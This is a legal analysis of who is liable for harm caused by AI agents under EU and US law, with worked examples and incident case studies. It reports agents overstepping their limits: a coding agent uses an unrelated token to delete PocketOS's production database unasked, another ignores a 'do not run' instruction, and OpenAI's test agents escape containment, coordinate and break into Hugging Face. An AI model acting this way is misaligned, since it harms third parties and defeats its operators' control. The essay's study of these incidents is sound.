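The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the directive's return in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and do not call the charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

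Neither argument fully addresses the problem. The Product Liability Directive already treats an AI system that burns down a house much as it treats the charger. The AI Act sets rules for how companies should make and use AI safely, but it mostly does not give victims who have lost money the right to compensation they need.

### Free and open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts an agent's code on a public site is therefore not a manufacturer. If a company builds that code into a product and sells it, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the code.

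Software supplied for free can still be commercial. A developer supplies software commercially if it asks for personal data in return and uses the data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. The company's licence may also fail the directive's description of open source, which requires that anyone be free to run, study, change and redistribute the software. Some model licences forbid certain uses or exclude large competitors.

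### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which the 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve states had drafts, and the firm expected Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven others, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

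Delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a state is late in putting the directive into national law, its courts must keep applying existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

National laws may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it permits. For example, it lets countries deny manufacturers the defence that science could not have revealed the defect. Finland will continue to deny it, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith also found that Finland and Sweden had drafted a test for presuming a defect that is easier to meet than the directive's "excessive difficulties", and doubted whether the directive allows this.

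An agent already on sale in November 2026 may not stay under the old rules for long, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Under the recitals, this includes changes made by a software update or by an AI system's own learning. Ordinary updates do not make a product new, but an update that gave a shopping assistant control of the front-door lock probably would.

### Providers and deployers in the AI Act

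The AI Act assigns safety duties rather than compensation, and it uses slightly different roles. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official copy of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as one who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. Both the small firm behind the trading agent and the company that trained the model would be providers.

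The heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. They have to manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and assess the system against the Act's requirements before release. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, or anyone else, takes over these duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already in use.
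- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but still has to help. Since an amendment in July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about the system's known limitations and failure modes. This partly addresses the problem that the maker knows how a model fails while the customer knows what it is for. But the original provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious providers will probably include this in their terms.

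*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a Brussels think tank, shows how easily a deployer might become a provider without noticing. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the company gives the chatbot to all its staff and somebody in human resources uses it to compare candidates, it is unclear whether the company becomes a provider. The question is harder still with an agent that has access to the company's files and email, because it might start ranking candidates on its own as a step towards some other goal. Article 25 depends on somebody changing the system's purpose, which nobody did in this case. Schnurr concludes that the provision is poorly suited to such systems. The Commission's guidelines on it were still unfinished in June 2026.

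A separate test applies to changes to the model itself. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, Commission guidance from July 2025 makes a modifier the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. The guidance suggests a threshold of about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) uses far less. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidance establishes who is responsible for smaller changes, so possibly nobody has to update the model's documentation.

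Most of the duties that Article 25 transfers do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delay also affects compensation, because a victim can get a presumption of defect by showing that a product broke a mandatory safety rule, but cannot rely on the AI Act's high-risk requirements for this until they apply.

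### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The best-known ruling on AI concerned Character.AI, a chatbot app whose users talk to fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google.

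The company argued that the app was a service and that the harm came from ideas, which product liability does not cover. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando partly agreed. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

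European law draws a similar line, since the new directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader who had followed a newspaper's mistaken health tip and left grated horseradish on her foot for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An agent that gives bad advice may be treated much the same way. An agent that sends a payment or unlocks a door is easier to treat as a product, because the harm comes from what the software did.

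The claim against Google is more relevant to model providers. Character's founders had worked on conversational AI at Google before starting the company, and Garcia alleged that the app's model began there. Google replied that it had not designed or run the app. Conway let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component part, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google was substantially involved in integrating its models into the app.

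American courts usually hold the supplier of a general-purpose part liable only if the part is defective or the supplier helped design the finished product. A provider that rents the same model to thousands of businesses would normally be liable only for defects in the model. A provider whose engineers helped a customer build its agent would face a greater risk of liability, but few providers have such close ties to a customer.

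In January 2026, before anyone had to prove these allegations, Character, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The ruling is one trial judge's decision on whether the case could go ahead, and other courts are free to disagree.

### Developers and deployers in the AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would make AI systems products under federal law. A victim could sue the developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. A victim could also sue, without proving carelessness, if the developer supplied a system in an unreasonably dangerous, defective condition. The bill also covers financial harm, so victims like those of the trading agent could at least bring a claim. It has not passed, and like the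 CLARITY Act it will expire with the current Congress.

A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer in two main cases: if it substantially modified the system in a way the developer had neither authorised nor anticipated, or if it intentionally misused the system contrary to its intended use. In both cases, the modification or misuse must have led to the harm.

A deployer that had done neither could ask to be dismissed from the case, generally on condition that the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or could not be brought before the court, the deployer could have to pay in its place. Many states already similarly protect shopkeepers sued over sealed products that someone else made.

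The comparison with a shopkeeper is rather weak for agents, because a deployer chooses the agent's goal and gives it access to accounts, while a shop does not decide what a toaster will do after it is sold. The company that deployed the trading agent had not modified or misused the software, so it might be dismissed from the product liability claim even though it had handed over the signing key. The small firm would remain a defendant, and if it could not pay a $5 million judgment, the court would probably keep the company in the case too. The victims could still try to sue the company for negligence under state law.

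### A worked example: the landlord's heating agent

Suppose a European landlord buys an agent that answers tenants' questions and books repairs. A software firm built it on a model rented from a large provider. The landlord fine-tunes the model on its staff's past replies, which often urge tenants to save fuel. It then adds a tool that lets the agent control the boilers. One January weekend, the agent turns off the heating in a building to meet a fuel target. An elderly tenant develops hypothermia, and a frozen pipe bursts and ruins her furniture. Her losses are €50,000 for the injury and €4,000 for the furniture, and the landlord loses €20,000 in rent.

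Under the Product Liability Directive, the tenant can claim her €54,000 from whoever counts as the manufacturer. The landlord cannot claim the lost rent, because it is a company and its loss is purely economic.

The landlord becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside the software firm's control and then puts it into service. If the AI Act and other safety rules set no threshold for this kind of product, a modification is substantial when it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment. Fine-tuning an agent to sound like the landlord's staff probably would not meet that test. Connecting it to the boilers almost certainly would, because an agent that only booked repairs could not leave tenants without heat.

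It is harder to decide whether the change was outside the firm's control. If the firm sold boiler control as an optional feature, it consented to the modification and remains the manufacturer. If its terms forbade connecting the agent to heating equipment, the landlord becomes the manufacturer instead. A third possibility is that the firm only left a standard connector that accepts any tool. The recitals suggest that making something technically possible is not consent, but that passage is about connecting components rather than modifying a product.

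The landlord could still avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not changed. For example, the original scheduling software might have mistaken January for June. The tenant could then claim from the software firm. She could also claim from the model provider if the model was defective, but the provider would argue that the danger came from what others had built around it.

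The AI Act would probably leave the landlord a deployer. Heating a block of flats is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The July 2026 amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and a tool for saving fuel is not meant to do that. But if the landlord used the same agent to rank applicants for a caretaker's job, Article 25 would make the landlord the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that apply from December 2027. The landlord could therefore be the manufacturer of the agent that injured the tenant while remaining a deployer under the AI Act, or be a provider under the Act without being the manufacturer.

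If the building were in the United States, the tenant would struggle to hold the landlord liable as a manufacturer, because the landlord used the agent in its own business and did not sell it. She would more likely sue the landlord for negligence. The software firm could argue that the landlord's changes caused the harm, a defence that many states allow unless the changes were foreseeable.

| Regime | Landlord | Software firm | Model provider |
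|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, if it added the boiler tool without the firm's consent | Manufacturer, if it consented to the tool or the original agent was defective | Liable as a component maker if the model was defective |
| AI Act | Deployer, unless it gives the agent a high-risk purpose | Provider of the agent | Provider of the model, since the fine-tuning was minor |
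| US state law | Probably not a manufacturer, but may be negligent | Manufacturer, if the court treats the agent as a product | Component maker, liable if the model was defective or it helped to integrate it |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Liable as a developer, if the firm neither authorised nor anticipated the changes and they led to the harm | Developer | Possibly a developer of the model |

Both the directive and the AI LEAD Act give the software firm a reason to state exactly which tools customers may connect. A list helps the firm if a customer connects a tool that isn't on it, but it also makes the firm responsible for the tools it approves. Approving no tools would protect the firm better but make its agent much less useful.

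## The PocketOS deletion and the responsibility of businesses that deploy agents

The developer of an agent can list the tools that customers may connect to it, but has little control over which passwords they leave within its reach. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent found the equivalent of a password in a file at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, and used it to delete the company's live database, though nobody had asked for a deletion. PocketOS's founder blamed two suppliers, with some reason. But the rental businesses that lost their bookings were PocketOS's customers, and under most of the law their first claim would be against PocketOS.

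### Nine seconds on a Friday

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them. It found a mismatch in some login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway.

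To do that it needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says nobody at PocketOS knew it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using. The whole process took nine seconds. Railway's backups of the volume disappeared with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

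On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some recent PocketOS customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, as Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

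Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. (Git is a program that tracks versions of code.) Crane calls this a confession. It is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation, which may have little to do with what led to the action. The rule also did not literally apply, because deleting a cloud host's volume isn't a git command. The command the agent ran, which Crane and Railway both published, is better evidence.

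### What each company could have prevented

Crane's harshest criticism is of Railway. When a person made the same deletion on Railway's web dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours and let the person undo it until then, but it applied no such delay when a program sent the command directly. PocketOS could argue, as the victims did in the bZx case, that Railway knew how to prevent the loss because it had already protected another part of its service.

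Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane says that every Railway token gives complete control and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within a project, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. He concedes that the process did not make it obvious which kind to choose. Both accounts may be largely right. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have stopped the agent. But Crane wanted a token that could only change web addresses, and Abdelwahab does not describe one like that.

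Crane accuses Cursor of advertising safeguards that do not work. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a production environment. Crane says a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent deleted files and kept running commands even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Crane left the model's share of the responsibility for a later post. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, names both Anysphere and Anthropic as alleged developers of the system.

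PocketOS made mistakes of its own. It left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway, even though Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane defends the company by saying it had bought the best model on sale and given it explicit safety rules, much as the vendors advise. That is a fair answer to the charge of cutting corners, but it is less convincing about the token, because limiting what an agent can reach does not depend on how good the model is.

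| Company | What it could have done beforehand | What it said or did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model provider) | Train the model to stop and ask before deleting anything | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement when the data came back |
| Anysphere (agent developer) | Make Cursor get a person's approval for any command that deletes data | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement when the data came back |
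| Railway (cloud host) | Delay deletions by programs, as it did on its dashboard; steer customers towards narrower tokens | Recovered the data, extended the 48-hour delay to programs and promised to review how it issues tokens |
| PocketOS (deployer) | Keep the token away from the agent; keep a recent backup somewhere else | Blamed Cursor and Railway, and contacted lawyers |

Railway's change was probably the most efficient one available because it protects every customer, including those who have never thought about agents. Abdelwahab says it means the problem cannot happen again. This is true of deleted volumes, but an agent with a broad token could still do a lot of damage in other ways, such as by overwriting the bookings in a database.

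The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as both the deployer and a victim, and the law would treat it differently in each role. If PocketOS sued Railway or Anysphere, its own carelessness could reduce its damages, and the suppliers' terms of service might also cap them. A rental business suing PocketOS would not have to work out which of the four companies was most to blame. It could argue that PocketOS had promised a working booking system and failed to provide one.

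### An employee, a contractor or a tool

Suppose a PocketOS employee had carelessly deleted a stranger's data. Under vicarious liability, PocketOS would have to pay for the damage even if it had hired, trained and supervised the employee perfectly. The wrong has to fall within the scope of the job, but courts interpret that scope broadly. It usually includes work done badly or in a way the employer has forbidden, so a written rule against destructive commands would not help PocketOS much.

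If an independent contractor had caused the deletion, PocketOS would normally not be liable for the contractor's mistake. The traditional reason is that an employer can control how an employee does a job, while a client generally pays a contractor for a result. Courts look at the actual relationship as well as the label in the contract. A client can still be liable for choosing an obviously incompetent contractor, or for breaches of certain duties that the law does not let anyone delegate, such as some duties to keep premises safe.

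A tool commits no wrong. If somebody drops a hammer on a passer-by, liability depends on whether that person was careless or the hammer was defective, in which case the claim is against its maker. American agency law treats software as a tool. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Whittaker's point that an employer's liability does not carry over to software reflects the same idea in English law.

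An AI agent has something in common with all three. The deployer gives it a goal and leaves it to find the means, as with a contractor. The deployer can also watch every step and interrupt it, which is closer supervision than most employees would accept. But the law classes the agent as a tool, so a business that replaces an employee with an agent may end up paying for fewer of the mistakes made in that job.

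Suppose a payroll firm's clerks carelessly send five payments a year to the wrong people, and each mistake costs an outsider €2,000. Where the law allows claims for that kind of loss, the firm owes €10,000. The firm then gives the work to an AI agent that makes as many mistakes. If reasonable testing would have prevented two of the five, the firm owes €4,000 for its own carelessness, and the outsiders bear the other €6,000.

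A contract between the victim and the deployer closes part of the gap. A firm that has promised to pay the right people breaks its promise whoever makes the mistake, and for the same reason the rental businesses have a fairly simple claim against PocketOS. But software companies often limit such claims in their terms, and some victims have no contract to rely on, such as the outsiders who lost $5 million to the trading agent.

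A deployer has a much harder time avoiding responsibility under contract law for a deal its agent makes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. A shop whose purchasing agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50 cannot get out of the order just because nobody there had read it.

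One could argue for treating agents like employees and making deployers pay for every mistake that looks careless. The main objection is that an employer can retrain or discipline a worker, while the deployer of a rented model cannot change the model. But employers are liable for their employees' mistakes even when they could not have supervised them any better, partly because a business that profits from an activity should bear the losses it typically causes. That reason seems to apply equally to a business that profits from an agent.

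### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision against a deployer concerns a much simpler system. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of getting their ticket, even if they had already travelled. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and Air Canada refused a refund.

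In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars, made up of 651 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity was Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline barely explained, though people often quote it as Air Canada's own.

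Rivers treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt won by showing negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its information was accurate. Rivers did not apply vicarious liability.

The decision has less detail on what reasonable care would have required. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers could not examine how the airline had tested it. He relied on the contradiction between the chatbot and the policy page, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one against the other. A company that presented test records might do better. As a small-claims decision, it does not bind other courts, although lawyers around the world now cite it.

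### Google's AI summaries

A German court has since gone further, in a case where the company had both built and deployed the AI. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing business and the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. Google's AI Overview, shown above the ordinary results, answered yes. It described the publisher as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and often changing its name, and falsely linked it to dubious companies. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publisher.

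The regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on 28 May that the overview was Google's own statement. Google had argued that it merely displayed what other people had written, and that a search engine must act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The court found that the overview had its own wording and structure, and contained claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google had influence over its algorithms. European law's protection for companies that merely host other people's content therefore did not apply.

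Google also said that sensible users know they should check the links. The court replied that people remain responsible for a false statement even if readers could find out it is false. It added that the overviews would not be very useful if users had to check every source anyway.

The judges also worried that the publisher would have nobody to sue if Google had not made the false claims, because the linked websites had not made them either. Justice Breyer raised much the same worry in *Janus*.

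Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, remarks that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. The practical result was modest, however, as the court issued an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and awarded no damages. Under German law, a victim can demand that someone stop a violation without proving fault, but normally has to prove fault to get damages.

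The court also left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. It did not need to decide this because the publisher had complained in February, first by letter and email and then through Google's form, and Google had not compared the overview with its sources. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

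Part of the court's reasoning for holding Google responsible would not apply to a business that rents its model. If Air Canada had used somebody else's model, it could have truthfully said that it had no influence over the algorithms. But it would still have introduced the chatbot and offered it to customers, which were the court's other grounds. Rivers's approach does not depend on who built the AI. A publisher who found false claims in a rented chatbot's answers could perhaps take legal action against the business whose site showed them, and argue separately about the model provider.

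### California's ban on blaming the AI

A California statute now takes the same position as the tribunal in the Air Canada case. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, effective January 2026. The section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

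The definition of AI covers any machine-based system, whatever its degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. Both Cursor's agent and an airline's chatbot would qualify. All the companies in the PocketOS chain that developed or used the agent would be subject to the ban, but Railway might not be, because it only received the command.

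The ban does not make anyone liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, stresses that plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their claim. It found no defendant who had won with the banned argument, and cited the Air Canada case as one where a defendant had tried it. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the ban as narrow but targeted, which seems about right.

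The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI behaved. To prevent this, the Senate added a clause in September 2025 that preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

Foreseeability is the most important of these. Negligence law generally requires people to guard only against harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) pointed out that AI can behave in ways that neither its developers nor its deployers can foresee, and that courts may struggle as a result. So a company cannot argue that the agent caused the harm on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and the two arguments could sound very similar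 to a jury.

The second argument should get weaker as incidents accumulate. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. After April 2026, a business that leaves a powerful token where a coding agent can read it will struggle to argue that a deletion was unforeseeable. PocketOS itself has a better case, but Crane's post lists several earlier incidents in which Cursor's agents had destroyed people's files. The list supports PocketOS's complaint against Cursor, though a rental business's lawyer could also use it to ask why PocketOS had not been more careful, at least if Crane knew about those incidents before the deletion.

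A deployer can reduce what it pays by showing that others were also at fault, but not always by their full share. Suppose an agent that manages a Californian apartment building switches off the stairwell lights, and a tenant falls. A jury values her medical bills and lost wages at $100,000 and her pain at $200,000, and finds the building's owner 70% at fault and the software firm 30%. Under California law, she can collect all of the $100,000 from the owner, who may then try to recover $30,000 from the firm. For pain and similar losses, each defendant owes only its own share, so the owner owes $140,000. If the software firm is bankrupt, the owner pays $240,000 in total and the tenant doesn't receive the other $60,000.

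The jury presumably could not assign a share of fault to the agent, since an agent is neither a person nor an entity. Any fault would therefore have to go to people and companies, which may be the statute's most useful effect.

### Workday as the employers' agent

A victim can still sue a supplier directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the supplier may be liable because it acted as an agent in the older legal sense of a person or company that acts on another's behalf. Workday sells software that many employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer had turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for race, age and disability discrimination.

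Workday was not the employer in any of these cases, but the federal discrimination laws count an employer's agent as an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed Mobley to continue on that basis, because employers had allegedly let Workday decide which candidates to reject and which to advance, which is traditionally part of an employer's job. Lin distinguished this from an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by its own criteria, which hands no decision to the spreadsheet's maker. She thought it made no difference that Workday allegedly did the job with AI instead of people, since otherwise employers could avoid the discrimination laws by buying software.

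Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers, and dismissed the claim that it had discriminated on purpose. The remaining claim, which does not require proof of intent, was that its software disproportionately affected certain groups.

In May 2025 she let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join if Workday's software had screened them out since September 2020. The group could be enormous, since Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications with its software in that period. The company denies that its products discriminate and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. Lin ruled only that the claims could proceed, not that any discrimination had taken place.

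Lin's theory avoids the problem that software is not a person. The agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company that can be sued, and it used AI to do the work. Employers also stay responsible under the theory, because someone who delegates a decision normally remains responsible for it. A supplier is most exposed to liability when its product makes the decision by itself, which is also when customers find the product most valuable.

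It would be difficult to extend this to PocketOS. The discrimination laws expressly mention agents, and ordinary negligence law has no equivalent clause that treats a supplier as if it were its customer. PocketOS arguably delegated programming to Anysphere, as employers delegated screening to Workday, but it kept more of the job than Workday's customers allegedly did. It chose the task, ran the agent on its own files and could have approved each command.

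### Amazon, Perplexity and whose visit it is

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, raises a more basic question about an agent's actions. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent. A user can sign in to Amazon and tell the agent to find and buy something. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, saying that Comet disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against entering computers without authorisation, and a similar California law.

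Perplexity argues that when its agent shops on Amazon, the visitor is the user. Customers may shop there with their own accounts, and Perplexity says an agent acting on their instructions has the same permissions they do. Amazon says the visitor is Perplexity, which needs Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney, also of the federal court in San Francisco, found that Amazon was likely to win because it could probably prove that Comet entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of the site. A precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company could not keep collecting data from Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed.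 Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit put Chesney's order on hold later in March.

If an agent's maker counts as the one entering a service, it cannot always defend itself by citing its customer's instructions. That does not make the maker responsible for everything the agent does once inside. Chesney decided who needed permission to enter and did not consider who would pay if Comet bought the wrong product. The ruling also depends on Amazon having refused permission. Railway had never told Cursor to stay away and was encouraging customers to connect coding agents to its service, so it would have trouble arguing that the agent at PocketOS was trespassing.

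Chesney's approach has another advantage for website owners. Amazon has little wish to sue its own shoppers, most of whom have only asked for help with an order, and Perplexity is a single defendant that can change how every copy of Comet behaves.

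## The Hugging Face intrusion: a developer running its own agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, whereas Perplexity intended its agent to enter Amazon's site. OpenAI had trained the models, built the agents and set them to work, so no other company shared its control over them. It is much less certain that American law holds anyone responsible for a break-in that no person intended.

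### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave agents exercises in breaking into practice software, including some that none of its models had ever solved. The agents ran in a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck got out of this environment and looked for answers elsewhere. Agents running on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face.

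The attack on Hugging Face began around 10 July and lasted about two and a half days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged messages to coordinate the attack and about 700 had carried it out, as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

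In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw that an agent was exchanging messages with others and that agents had reached the internet. OpenAI had allowed neither. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. Security staff closed the weaknesses they knew about, but the people leading the response did not realise that the agents had been working together, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

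Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, days afterwards. In its August report, OpenAI instead says its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July and its staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day. Either way, OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face had detected the agents and stopped them by itself.

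### Control without an instruction

OpenAI was the model provider, the agent developer and the deployer. It alone could retrain the agents, change their instructions, limit what they could reach or shut them down, and it ran the tests for its own benefit. After the PocketOS deletion, four companies could each point to something that another should have done, but OpenAI has no comparable party to blame. Since it was clearly in control, a court would have to decide whether that control is enough to make it liable for a harmful act it did not ask for.

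OpenAI did ask for something similar, since the agents' job was to hack. But it had chosen practice programs as their targets, not Hugging Face. If a locksmithing student who cannot open the practice lock burgles the examiner's house to find the key, the student has committed a crime and the school probably hasn't. In OpenAI's case, the intruders were agents rather than a person, which leaves only OpenAI to hold responsible.

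### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

A person who did what the agents did would almost certainly break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. But its main offences require someone to enter a computer knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to enter Hugging Face's.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that a prosecutor could rely on recklessness instead. One clause of the Act covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that OpenAI may have been reckless to test a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and with even a restricted link to the outside world. That seems a fair description of the risk, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the clause still requires the entry to be intentional.

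The two precedents they cite are weak support because both defendants deliberately sent software into other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried, though not very well, to contain its agents. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he hadn't meant to do any damage, because he had meant the program to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a software update that Porsche had sent on purpose but that had allegedly damaged a customer's car by accident.

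The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sets out three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack somebody, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. If the user gives a vague goal to an agent with known hacking skills, the user's guilt may depend on how foreseeable the break-in was. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated, criminal intent is very hard to prove. OpenAI's case seems to fall between the second and third situations. The company had not anticipated an attack on Hugging Face, but it had assigned a hacking task, reduced the safeguards and missed earlier signs of trouble.

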